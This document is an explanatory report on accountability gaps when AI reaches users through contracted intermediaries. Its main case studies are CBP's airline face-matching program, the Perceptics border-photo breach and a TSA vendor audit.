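# Accountability gaps when AI reaches users through contracted intermediaries

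## The parties between an AI model and its user

An AI supply chain is the set of organizations that together bring an AI system to its users. One company trains a model, others resell access to it or build it into products, and another offers the product to the public. Each company has a contract with its own supplier and customers, but usually with no one further along the chain. After a failure, it may emerge that no company was both responsible for checking the system's answers, or warning the people they affect, and able to do so.

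### Who stands where

Suppose an online electric bicycle shop buys a chatbot from a small software firm to answer customers' questions. The firm has no language model of its own, so it rents one through a cloud platform, which offers access under an agreement with the model's developer, the model provider. The cloud platform is a distributor because it passes on access to a model that another organization made. The software firm is the integrator because it turns the model into a product, writing standing instructions for it and connecting it to the shop's catalog and order records. The shop is the deployer because it puts the chatbot to use with its customers. Distributors, integrators and deployers are all intermediaries.

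The customer who types a question is the end user. Often the chatbot's output also affects someone else, who is called an affected person. For example, if a customer complains about a missing parcel, the chatbot may draft a note to the delivery company that names the courier as a suspected thief. The courier could lose his job because of the note, even though he has never opened the shop's website.

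A customer's question goes from the shop's site to the software firm's servers, which send it to the model through an API, an interface that lets one firm's software send requests to a model running on another's computers. The reply comes back the same way, so the software firm sells a product built around a model it never holds. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, give real examples of such repackaging: exam-monitoring software for universities that runs on Amazon's face recognition, and copywriting software that runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.

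One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. The parties also need not all be technology companies. US Customs and Border Protection has airlines photograph departing travelers for its face-matching service. Laws such as the EU's AI Act have their own definitions of "provider" and "deployer".

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

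A party is responsible when it has a duty, as the software firm does if it has promised to test the chatbot before every update. It is liable when it must pay for a failure. Accountability is the obligation to explain oneself to someone who can pass judgment, and its usual definition comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), a German paper on automated decisions in organizations, sets out his 2007 definition as a social relationship with five parts: an actor, a forum to which the actor must answer, the relation between the two, the content and terms of the account, and the consequences the actor may face. For the bicycle shop, the forum might be a consumer protection agency, which can ask how the shop tested its chatbot and fine the shop if it finds the answer poor. Cobbe and colleagues likewise distinguish accountability as a virtue,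 which a company can claim without any forum, from accountability as a mechanism, and they use the second sense.

The three do not always go together. The shop may have to compensate a customer for an error that began in the model, and the software firm may skip its promised tests without anyone asking about them. Payment also addresses only part of a harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between halting, correcting, compensating for and preventing a harm. A check from the shop compensates the courier but leaves the note in the delivery company's files unchanged.

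### Four conditions for a duty to hold

An accountability gap is a duty for which no single party meets all four of these conditions: being obliged to act, able to see the problem, able to fix it, and answerable for failure. For example, if a manufacturer recalls a bicycle battery as a fire risk and a chatbot keeps describing it as safe to charge overnight, somebody has to stop those answers. Any one of the conditions can fail while the other three hold.

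- The software firm may lack only the obligation. It reads the conversation logs, could correct the chatbot's instructions in minutes, and has to justify its work to the shop every quarter. But its contract covers speed and uptime, and neither a clause nor a law makes it compare answers with recall notices.
- The shop may lack only sight. It owes its customers safe advice, can switch the chatbot off and will face a regulator if a battery burns. The logs sit with the software firm, which does not share them.
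- Give the shop those logs and it may still be unable to act, because only the software firm can edit or disable the chatbot and its support desk takes a week to reply.
- Answerability fails where the software firm has promised to check, has the logs and can make the correction, but the shop has no right to inspect the work, nobody else asks, and a missed check costs the firm nothing.

Probably the more common case is a chain in which each condition is met by some company, but no single company meets them all. The shop has the duty and answers to the regulator, the software firm has the logs, and only the model provider can repair a fault in the model itself. Each company can then truthfully point to something it lacked.

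The test is deliberately strict. Two firms that share logs and fix faults together may serve customers well even though neither meets all four conditions alone, but their arrangement lasts only as long as both cooperate. If one stops, it matters who must answer for that. The firms can also close the gap by contract, so dividing the work does not by itself create one. In this example, a clause giving the shop its logs and an off switch would be enough.

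*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes something close to this test, but uses it to allocate responsibility along the chain, whereas the four conditions here only establish whether anyone effectively has a duty. It would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Knowledge corresponds to sight, and control and preventive capacity correspond to the ability to act. Contribution is an extra element that bears on who ought to have a duty.

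### Many hands and the accountability horizon

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them to account for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, pointing out that groups and organizations write software, often with components that others made. As Cobbe and colleagues recount, she also observed that software vendors claimed strong property rights in their products while disclaiming accountability for what the products did.

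Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since changed. In the 1990s, a vendor assembled its components into one product and shipped it. Today, component suppliers keep running their components as services, and can change or withdraw them after the product is on sale. Many organizations, as well as many people, are now involved, and typically none of them controls the whole. The chain can also differ from one request to the next, since the result from one service may determine which other service receives the data.

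The paper's best-known idea is the accountability horizon, the point beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but it may not know who is involved beyond that. The bicycle shop knows its software firm and may have heard which model the chatbot runs on, but it has no contact with the company that made the model. The model provider may know the cloud platform as a customer without knowing that a bicycle shop uses its model.

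Many AI laws and guidelines rely on risk assessment. Judging a system's risk requires knowing how the developer built and tested the model, and also what the deployer uses it for and on whom. The provider knows the first and its customers know the second. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both, and they doubt that risk management suits such chains at all. They think obvious remedies, such as requiring providers to identify their customers and monitor use, would let people see only a step or two further along the chain.

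The argument is conceptual, with examples but no measurements, and it seems stronger for some duties than for others. The shop needs the transcripts to notice bad advice about a recalled battery, but it doesn't need to know how anyone trained the model. If the chatbot works less well for people who write in a certain dialect, the shop may never notice, and would struggle to trace the cause if it did.

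Some of what the parties in a chain cannot see is mundane. Companies steer a language model with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organization in a chain can add its own instructions and see only those. A shop's chatbot may therefore follow rules that the shop has never read. Faults can also arise when parts that each worked in their makers' tests are combined. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* lists this as one reason why suppliers do not pass warnings down the chain, along with commercial secrecy and the possibility that a supplier does not know it has created a risk.

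### How engineers see their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) asked 27 engineers who build AI components what they thought they owed to people further down the supply chain. The engineers worked in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Most acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, and most thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

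Which other party an engineer held responsible depended on the engineer's place in the supply chain. One far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer makes gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain had built translation demos from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the parts, assumed that the next engineer would know about biased translations, and placed the final responsibility with the client who deployed the service. Even a technical lead close to the end users, who built virtual-reality software for defense clients, saw the duty as someone else's. He was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, so that he could "turn a blind eye" to some social aspects of the work.

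Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the long-standing practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity is good engineering, but it also teaches people that what happens outside their part is not their concern. Work routines reinforce this attitude. One participant had no time in his week for such questions because nobody above him had asked him to consider them, and several teams handed their ethics paperwork to contractors.

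The interviews also contain evidence that the engineers could do more than they thought. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector, which finds faces, into a system that identifies people, though a determined person could still build one with more effort. On another team, an engineer watched a client's footage of garment workers, which she may have been the only person there to look at. The workers' day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realized that the software would flag their breaks. Her team let the project slide until the client gave up.

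The study is based on interviews with 27 people, some of them found through personal contacts and referrals, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. They record what engineers believe, and a company may well have lawyers or sales staff who handle the duties its engineers disown. The study's narrower finding, about how people along a chain can lose their sense of obligation without meaning any harm, is believable.

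### Maps of real supply chains

Researchers have only recently begun to chart these chains at scale. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt. The team started from 36 model providers, ran Google searches month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting dataset covers about 9,700 organizations and other actors. After the team dropped rarely mentioned actors, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained. In a hand check of 50 relationships, 45 were right on every point, four had sources the team could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

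In one chain in the data, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to OpenAI's models through a license for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80 percent of the ties. This is partly a result of the method, since searches that begin with 36 large providers will mostly find those providers' partners. The map also counts announced relationships, not money or traffic. Its larger weakness for questions of accountability is that it omits private contracts, so a bicycle shop and its software firm would almost certainly be missing.

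*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It draws on public information and correspondence with the developers. Nearly all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only four came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself, a serious omission because tests of the underlying model do not cover the tools and instructions that an integrator adds. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Firms may have run tests and shown them to customers privately, but an affected person could not read those results. By default, most of the agents also do not disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

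Studies of open models come closer than either map to showing a duty getting lost, because licenses are public and a program can compare them. Developers share models on the website Hugging Face and application code on GitHub. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. It found that in 35.5 percent of the steps from model to application, the application's developer dropped restrictive license terms by issuing it under looser ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found that licenses also drift from restrictive to permissive as developers adapt one another's models.

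Even permissive licenses require anyone who passes the work on to include the license text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application to see whether this happens. They counted only cases where the original included both.

| Step | Links checked | Copyright notice kept |
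|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 58 | 16 (27.6%) |
| Model to application | 2,104 | 121 (5.75%) |

The developers could see the notice and could have copied its few lines with little effort. It seems they mostly lacked anyone who would ask them to. Hugging Face requires license files but does not enforce the rule, and only 3.2 percent of the permissively labeled models in the study had the full paperwork to begin with.

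The 5.75 percent figure probably overstates the number of broken duties. The researchers searched for the exact wording of each notice, so a paraphrase counted as a loss. They also identified applications by the code that loads a model, but a program that downloads the model from Hugging Face may not be redistributing it, so the duty may never have arisen. The figures also concern models that anyone can download. A model behind an API stays on computers that the provider or its distributor controls, and either can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. A developer cannot do this to someone who has already downloaded its model.

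## The audit of airlines in the US biometric exit program

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gives airlines access to its face-matching software through something close to an API. Airlines photograph passengers at the departure gate and send the pictures to CBP, which runs the software on computers it controls. CBP depends on the airlines for everything done at the gate and for how the photos are handled afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this arrangement from May 2019 to September 2020. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) found that CBP had given the airlines clear duties but had rarely checked whether they carried them out.

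### Why airlines take the photos

In 1996 Congress ordered a system for recording entries and exits, partly to identify foreign visitors who overstay. Since 2004 the law has also called for biometric records, such as fingerprints or face images. Collecting them on arrival was fairly easy, because every passenger passes an inspection booth. US airports generally have no such checkpoint for people leaving, so for years Customs and Border Protection (CBP) knew who had flown out mainly from the passenger lists that airlines sent it.

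CBP tested fingerprint readers and iris scanners before it chose face recognition, which could use photos the government already had. In 2017 it launched the Traveler Verification Service and began recruiting airlines and airports as voluntary partners. The partners buy the cameras and run the boarding, and CBP matches the faces. By May 2020, 27 airports had the system at one or more gates, and it had verified more than 7 million departing travelers on 54,000 flights.

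In this chain, the airline is the deployer, the gate agent who operates the camera is the end user, and the traveler is an affected person. CBP is technically an integrator because it built its service around a private vendor's matching algorithm.

### From passenger list to boarding

The process begins before anyone reaches the gate.

1. Six hours before departure, the service takes the flight's passenger list and searches government databases for photos of the people on it. These come from passports, visas and earlier border inspections. The service converts each photo into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and stores the templates as a gallery for that flight. If the airline adds passengers, the service updates the gallery.
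2. At the gate, each passenger stands in front of a camera. The agent may need several attempts to get a usable picture. The system encrypts the photo and sends it to the service.
3. The service makes a template of the new photo and compares it with the gallery. It has to pick the passenger out of one flight's travelers, which is far easier than searching everyone with a passport.
4. The answer comes back as a match or no match, which the equipment displays as a colored light. The agent sees no name or other personal information. After a match, the passenger boards, and CBP can record the departure as "confirmed", where previously it had only the airline's report.
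5. If repeated attempts fail, the agent compares the passenger's face with the passport by eye.

In 2018, CBP's rules for the manual check let airline agents check US citizens' passports themselves but required them to call CBP about any foreign national who did not match. If no officer came in time, the airline could leave the traveler behind. But CBP officers were seldom at the gates. They could receive no-match alerts on their work phones, but testers found in 2019 that officers did not respond because the alerts contained nothing they could act on. GAO describes the manual check simply as the airline agents' job.

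CBP keeps photos of US citizens for up to 12 hours and photos of foreign nationals for up to 75 years, but airlines are not allowed to keep any.

### What airlines agreed to

To join, an airline signs the last page of CBP's *Biometric Air Exit Business Requirements* (2018), a nine-page document that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The main duties are these:

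- The airline and its technology suppliers must delete every photo immediately after sending it to CBP. They may ask permission to keep the match result, but not the picture.
- They may not use the photos for purposes of their own.
- The airline must post signs approved by CBP near the cameras, so that travelers know who is photographing them and why.
- It must give CBP a "mutually agreeable method" of checking that it deletes the photos, and must let CBP inspect its code, encryption and network connections.
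- It must train gate staff in the manual procedure and report any cybersecurity incident promptly.
- Its contracts with suppliers must include a flow-down clause that binds them to the same requirements.

CBP also approved each airline's equipment in advance, down to the cameras' serial numbers. The terms are fairly demanding and extend to the airline's suppliers, so the problem GAO found did not come from a missing clause. However, the document includes no timetable for audits and no penalty for breaking the rules.

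### One audit in three years

CBP first audited an airline partner in March 2020, about three years after the first partners joined. By May 2020 it had audited one of its more than 20 airline partners. That audit covered the carrier's privacy and security controls, and its results were not yet available when GAO finished its review.

CBP had no schedule for auditing the others. Officials had told GAO that they would add audit procedures to a new version of the requirements, but CBP issued that version in January 2020 without them. In May, CBP still had not written the procedures. Officials said they preferred to send them to each partner before its audit, because including them in the requirements would mean reissuing the whole document whenever the procedures changed.

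The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which CBP belongs, gave a more favorable account in its reply, pointing to an audit plan it had sent GAO in April 2020. The plan included interviews, security scans and simulated attacks on partners' systems. GAO's objection was that CBP had no schedule for auditing every partner. DHS still accepted the recommendation and promised four to six reviews a year once pandemic travel restrictions ended.

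Officials agreed that audits mattered but said they had generally not been a priority, partly because partners cannot access the CBP databases that store personal information. Although partners do lack this access, an airline could misuse photos taken by its own cameras without it.

Officials also believed that the airlines had no incentive to keep the photos. Industry representatives agreed, telling GAO that airlines and airports did not want the risk and liability. But privacy groups suggested that an airline might use the photos to admit passengers to its lounges by face recognition. They could also cite a CBP subcontractor that had broken the rules by copying traveler photos to its own network before a data breach in 2019. Officials added that the partners had agreed not to store or use the photos, but the purpose of an audit would be to check whether they complied.

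The officials may well have been right about the airlines. GAO reported no cases of an airline keeping photos, and an airline that did would risk a scandal for a modest gain. But CBP had very little evidence either way, and two other reviews that might have supplied some did not cover the question. CBP's privacy office was evaluating the whole program but did not plan to check individual partners, because it considered that the program office's responsibility. The team that tested the system at airports in 2019 did not assess privacy compliance because it lacked data. Both groups, like the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed, had a reason to leave the matter to someone else.

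The airlines met three of the four conditions for a duty to hold in deleting photos. They had the duty, they could see whether they had carried it out, and nothing prevented them from doing so. But they were hardly answerable for it, because CBP had the right to ask for proof and almost never did.

### Why signs went missing at shared gates

US citizens and some other travelers may decline the photo and have an agent check their passport instead, so they need to know they have a choice. When GAO's staff visited the Las Vegas airport in September 2019, they found a gate where the cameras had been running for about two months without signs. Local CBP officials had the signs in storage and put them up during the visit. At another gate, travelers could read that CBP kept citizens' photos for up to 14 days, although the limit had been 12 hours for more than a year.

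Some signs went missing because airlines share gates. An airline outside the program doesn't want face recognition notices displayed while its passengers board, so its staff sometimes take them down. The next participating airline must then put them back, and CBP officials admitted that this did not always happen. Airline staff and airport authorities also moved signs without telling CBP.

An airline outside the program can take a sign down without breaching CBP's requirements because it never signed them. A participating airline breaches them if it forgets to put the sign back, but CBP usually had nobody at the gate to notice. The program office said it was too small to carry out inspections and relied on CBP officers at each airport. Those officers told GAO that they lacked the staff to check every flight, and no CBP policy required them to. CBP nevertheless accepted that it was ultimately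 responsible for informing travelers.

Even where the signs were up, they were of limited use. Travelers who did not want a photo could ask a CBP officer or gate agent for "alternative procedures", but the signs did not explain what these were, and there was usually no officer to ask. Privacy groups told GAO that staff had warned people who declined that they could face extra scrutiny, longer waits or being refused boarding. CBP said that declining had no consequences for travelers entitled to do so. But most foreign nationals could face serious consequences for declining, and under the 2018 requirements airlines had to warn them that they might lose their visas. Gate agents therefore had to know which rule applied to each traveler.

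CBP's information line was also of little help to travelers. GAO called it five times between November 2019 and January 2020. Each time, either the line was out of order or the operator did not know where CBP was using face recognition.

### Accurate matches, missing photos

CBP had measured its own software's performance much more thoroughly. An agency test unit evaluated the system in May and June 2019, visiting the Detroit and Orlando airports and John F. Kennedy in New York.

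| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed travelers correctly matched | At least 90% | 98% |
| Travelers matched to someone else's photo | At most 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| Eligible travelers photographed | At least 97% | About 80% |

The first result draws on seven months of data from more than 1,800 flights. For the second, the testers compared more than 600,000 travelers with galleries from flights earlier than their own, where the service should have found no matches. At the measured rate, about nine in every 100,000 travelers would match a stranger. GAO reviewed the methods and judged both figures reliable.

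These results have limits, however. CBP switched to a different algorithm in March 2020, after the test. CBP had also found almost no difference in accuracy between demographic groups, but its data covered age, gender and nationality, not race or ethnicity.

The accuracy figures also leave out anyone whose photo never reached the service. The third row covers foreign nationals who took flights that used the system and whose biometrics CBP may legally collect. If the airlines photographed 80 percent of these travelers and the service matched 98 percent of those photographed, it confirmed the departure of only about 78 percent of the whole group.

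Technical problems caused part of the shortfall. The testers saw cameras malfunction at all three airports, and some gates had wrongly configured systems. Gate agents caused the rest by sometimes skipping the camera for whole categories of passengers, such as families or people in wheelchairs, to speed up boarding. They checked these passengers' passports by eye, and CBP received no photo.

GAO's staff saw the same things when they watched five flights board in 2019. On one flight, camera and lighting problems kept the service from matching about a quarter of the passengers. GAO alerted CBP, which then found similar problems on other flights at that airport. CBP had only five analysts monitoring the system's performance, and each week they reviewed two randomly chosen flights per airport, so a fault at one terminal could go unnoticed for days or weeks. Officials acknowledged that the system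 could send automatic alerts, but CBP had not set them up.

Officials had also counted on the airlines to maintain photo quality, since bad pictures delay boarding. That incentive probably does lead airlines to fix broken cameras, but an agent with a line of waiting passengers can board them faster by skipping the camera. The airline's interest in leaving on time can therefore work against CBP's interest in a complete record.

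The test unit recommended that CBP set standards for the cameras and find out why they kept failing. CBP decided against further action. Officials did not want to dictate which equipment airlines bought or make them photograph everyone, because they needed good relations with the airlines to recruit more of them. Officials also expected the capture rate to rise as staff and travelers got used to the cameras. GAO replied that familiarity would not help if agents kept skipping the camera.

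The missed target did not delay the program, which DHS approved for full deployment in December 2019. DHS's director of testing had found no clear, measurable benefit to CBP officers' work at airports and would normally have rated the system "not operationally effective". He instead created a new category, "potential to be operationally effective", because the system made departure records more reliable.

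### What became of the recommendations

GAO made five recommendations, and DHS agreed to all of them. The web page for GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) records how each one closed.

| Recommendation to CBP | What CBP did | GAO's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Make privacy notices complete and current | Listed locations and opt-out information online, trained call center staff | Implemented |
| Keep signs up wherever it uses face recognition | Surveyed existing signs, sent out new ones, wrote procedures | Implemented |
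| Plan and carry out privacy audits of partners, contractors and vendors | Made one, five and four assessments in fiscal years 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Implemented |
| Plan how to meet the photo target | Removed the target | Not implemented |
| Alert officials when performance falls too low | Documented its automatic reports and outage alerts | Implemented |

In August 2020, DHS accepted the recommendation to plan how to meet the photo target, but in the same reply announced that it would delete the target. CBP later explained that the target dated from 2017, when the agency thought it might own and run the cameras itself. It had since concluded that it could not require airlines to photograph every traveler, partly because it did not have enough staff for every gate. DHS approved the change in November 2022.

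Dropping the capture rate target was fair, since the agency had no power to enforce it, but it left the formal requirements without a minimum share of travelers whom the airlines should photograph. The capture rate was also the measure that depended most on the airlines, and the one the system had failed to meet.

The audit recommendation closed on rather generous terms. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Gambler (2022), a GAO director, welcomed the five assessments of air partners that CBP had finished by July 2022 and the three under way. CBP planned about four a year through 2025. She said that to satisfy the recommendation fully, CBP should complete its planned assessments and also audit its partners at land and sea ports and the contractors and vendors with access to personal information.

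GAO closed the recommendation on evidence that CBP supplied five months later. By then CBP had put its procedures in writing, reported ten assessments, and planned four more for fiscal year 2023. It had yet to assess sea partners, which it was due to do by fiscal year 2024, and GAO's closing note doesn't mention any assessments of contractors or vendors. "Implemented" therefore meant that CBP had a working plan for airlines and airports, although at four assessments a year, it would take over five years to assess each of the more than 20 airlines once.

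CBP's assessment plan covers both privacy and security. Each assessment includes a review of internal security controls and on-site tests for weaknesses in the partner's system. These tests are good at finding a camera system that outsiders could break into, but an airline that deliberately kept copies of the photos would be harder to catch unless the assessors also searched the places where it might store them.

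GAO's decision on alerts was generous too. In 2021 it accepted largely the same reports that DHS had listed in August 2020, when DHS asked GAO to close the recommendation immediately. CBP was still sampling two flights per airport per week. The automatic warnings it described covered outages and missing galleries, but staff still had to read the reports to spot a run of bad photos at one terminal.

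### The program since then

Gambler testified that by July 2022 CBP had brought face recognition for departures to 32 airports, though six were not using it at the time. The system was already in place for arrivals at every airport that receives international travelers.

The legal basis has since broadened. CBP's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), a rule in force since December 26, 2025, allows DHS to require a photo from every noncitizen leaving the country by air, land or sea. The old regulations allowed only pilot programs at a limited number of ports and exempted children under 14 and adults over 79. Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit* reports that the new rule ends these exemptions. US citizens may still decline, and CBP still promises to discard their photos within 12 hours.

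The rule requires travelers to provide a photo. CBP still collects departure photos mainly through partnerships with airlines "at select locations", and it expects to need three to five years to cover all commercial airports and seaports. According to Biometric Update's *DHS finalizes rule expanding biometric entry exit to foreign visitors*, CBP reports that most international passengers now go through face comparison at departure gates or inspection booths. Because this figure combines departures with arrivals, it gives little indication of how many departing travelers the airlines photograph. Liang (2026), in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, describes CBP's face checks as part of a wider move to digital identity. A month later, McConvey (2026), in *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system*, still listed incomplete exit systems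 among the obstacles.

CBP has also looked for ways to make the service more useful to airlines, which have their own duty to verify passengers' identities. In a Federal Register notice, CBP (2023) announced a voluntary test in which airlines could use its face matching to meet that duty. An airline that relies on the service for its own legal compliance has a better reason to keep the cameras working and to use them for every passenger.

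The signs have also improved. On a recent version, CBP (2026) calls the alternative to a photo "manual identity verification", which is clearer than the old wording. CBP also states on the sign that carriers delete the photos immediately and do not keep them for any purpose. Travelers cannot check this, and CBP can check it only at the airlines it assesses. For the rest, CBP relies on the airlines' own assurances.

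### How far the program resembles an API

CBP has described the program much as a software company might. In *Interview with US Customs and Border Protection*, published on the website of the airport technology company SITA, the agency called its offer to airlines "identity-as-a-service". CBP's planning document *Facial Recognition LCCE* (2024) describes a central system that works with any manufacturer's equipment and leaves private firms to invest in the kiosks and boarding gates.

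A model provider also resembles CBP in what it can observe. CBP receives every photo that an airline sends and can calculate how often matches fail, but its computers don't show whether the airline kept a copy or whether a sign was standing in front of the camera. A model provider can likewise process every API request without knowing whether the customer's product warns people that its answers come from a machine, or whether anyone checks those answers before acting on them. In the exit program, CBP had precise figures for the work its own service did but very few for the duties airlines carried out, and a company selling a model through an API could easily end up in the same position.

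CBP can notice when an agent skips the camera, because it holds the passenger list and can compare the number of people on a flight with the number of photos it receives. A model provider lacks this advantage because it has no list of the occasions when a customer should have used its model.

The comparison is also limited because CBP is a government agency. Congress can have it audited and call its officials to testify, and the public can request its documents. Outsiders learned much of what they know about its dealings with airlines in these ways. A company that sells access to a model does not face the same scrutiny, and its agreements with large customers may never become public.

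Although CBP is a government agency, it had limited power over the airlines because it needed their staff and cameras to do a job Congress had given it. An airline that disliked the rules could stay out of the program, and excluding a careless airline would have left CBP with fewer departures on record. A model provider may be in a stronger position in this respect, because cutting off a customer reduces its revenue but not its ability to carry out a legal duty.

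A model provider is in a weaker position than CBP to know its customers. CBP had a short list of airlines, each with a signed acknowledgment and approved equipment, yet it completed only ten assessments in three fiscal years. A model provider may have far more customers, and when a cloud platform resells access, some of them are beyond the provider's accountability horizon.

The two services also do very different work. The Traveler Verification Service only matches faces, so CBP could set error limits for it in advance. CBP reduced the privacy risk somewhat by sending back only a match or no match, without giving gate agents a traveler's file. That result is of little use for anything except boarding, so most of the privacy risk lies in the photo that the airline takes. A general-purpose language model can produce a cover letter for one request and a fraudulent invoice for the next, and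 its provider cannot restrict it to yes-or-no answers without removing most of what customers pay for.

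## Audits and investigations of other contracted AI systems

GAO did not report any airline keeping travelers' photos, but one of CBP's own subcontractors kept some, and a hacker stole them from its network. That breach is the first of five cases in which an official body examined how well an agency or company had supervised the outside firms it relied on for face recognition.

### Perceptics and the border photos

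In 2018 CBP began a pilot at the Anzalduas border crossing in Texas to test whether cameras could photograph people in moving cars well enough for the Traveler Verification Service to recognize them. It hired the technology company Unisys to design and install the system. Unisys hired Perceptics, which already supplied license plate readers for Border Patrol checkpoints, to install its own equipment for capturing faces.

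*Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the Office of Inspector General, the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, found that Perceptics staff visited the site at least three times between August 2018 and January 2019. Unisys and CBP had approved work orders for maintenance, such as replacing camera lenses. During the visits, the staff also plugged in an unencrypted hard drive and copied about 184,000 images of drivers and passengers. They took the drive to the company's office in Knoxville, Tennessee, and loaded the images onto a company server. Unisys ran its own inquiry and found that Perceptics had wanted the images to improve performance.

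By mid-May 2019 a hacker had broken into that network and demanded 20 bitcoin. Perceptics did not pay, and the hacker posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web. CBP estimated that the 184,000 image files contained about 100,000 distinct images and found 19 of them among the posted files. GAO's audit of the airline program, published less than three weeks before the OIG report, still repeated CBP's earlier statement that it had found none. The images had no names attached, and CBP's privacy staff rated the risk to the people in them as low.

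DHS OIG found that CBP's contract with Unisys and Unisys's subcontract with Perceptics both included all the relevant privacy and security clauses. The Perceptics employees had taken the required courses and signed the rules of behavior, and CBP had written 56 privacy documents for the wider program. But the computer at the crossing had an open USB port and held unencrypted images. Under DHS rules, CBP was responsible for securing the equipment, even though a subcontractor had supplied it.

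The contract also gave the companies one hour to report a suspected breach to the department. Perceptics told Unisys, Unisys chose not to tell CBP immediately, and CBP learned of the breach about a week later from a news article. A subcontractor tends to report to the firm that pays it, and that firm may have its own contract to protect. The software firm behind a shop's chatbot would be similarly tempted to delay telling the shop if it discovered a leak of customers' conversations.

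CBP withdrew the equipment, canceled Perceptics's access and had Unisys end the subcontract. In June 2019, CBP suspended Perceptics from federal contracting, then lifted the suspension in September after the company signed a compliance agreement. According to HSToday, Perceptics's chief executive, John Dalton, maintained that the company had acted within its contracts. DHS OIG interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed more than 250 documents, but it did not question Unisys or Perceptics, so its account relies heavily on written records from CBP and Unisys.

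CBP accepted OIG's three recommendations but disputed the finding that it had failed to safeguard the images. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020) reports that the agency blamed "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract". Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* recalls that Senator Ron Wyden had taken the opposite view the year before, saying that a government that collects sensitive information must protect it, whether or not it hires a company. They can both be right, since Perceptics broke rules that CBP had made easy to break.

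### Whether an audit would have caught it

Before the breach, CBP had never audited its contractors for privacy or security, although it had the right to. Its information security officials told GAO it was "unclear" whether an audit would have found this weakness, because protocols already prohibited contractors from downloading data.

Doubting the value of audits is reasonable if an audit means comparing contracts and training records with the requirements, because Perceptics would have passed. An auditor who tried to plug a drive into the computer at Anzalduas would have learned more. After the breach, CBP's security staff inspected equipment at other sites and identified potential weaknesses at four airports with similar systems.

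An auditor who searched Perceptics's servers would probably have found a violation even before they held any face images. The company had 105,000 license plate images from a contract that ended in 2010 and a pilot in 2016. CBP had allowed it to obtain them, but DHS OIG found that it had kept them beyond the one-year limit. An auditor who noticed this in early 2018 would have had good reason to ask what other data the company was keeping.

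CBP responded by disabling the USB ports, adding encryption and planning forensic examinations of vendors' hard drives to test their claims that they stored no images. It also sent its IT contractors a questionnaire and asked them to sign a guarantee that they complied with their contracts. The questionnaire and guarantee seem weak, given that Perceptics's employees had signed similar promises.

The breach also weakens CBP officials' argument that airlines and contractors have no incentive to keep photos. Perceptics made camera systems, and real images from a border crossing are useful for improving them. An airline has less use for such images. A software firm that builds AI products is more like Perceptics, because records of real use can help it improve those products.

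### The TSA's checkpoint vendor

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, checks identity with a face comparison system that photographs the passenger and compares the picture with the one on their identity document. In September 2026, *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reported on an audit of this technology by the same inspector general. The auditors found that a checkpoint vendor could access and extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the agency's knowledge.

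*DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that the inspector general's detailed findings are classified. The inspector general published only a summary, which refers to a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data.

The finding is that the vendor could have taken images, and it is not evidence that any were taken. Still, an agency that cannot tell when a vendor copies its data has little basis for assuring passengers that no copying has occurred. A passport image is also more useful to a thief than an anonymous photo of a driver because it includes a name, date of birth and document number.

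The audit is relevant to the doubt that CBP's officials had expressed. In at least this case, auditors established that a vendor could take images unnoticed, so an audit can find this kind of weakness if it examines what the equipment allows. Keeping the details secret is understandable, since publishing a weakness may help attackers, but it also prevents passengers from judging how serious the problem was or whether the TSA has fixed it.

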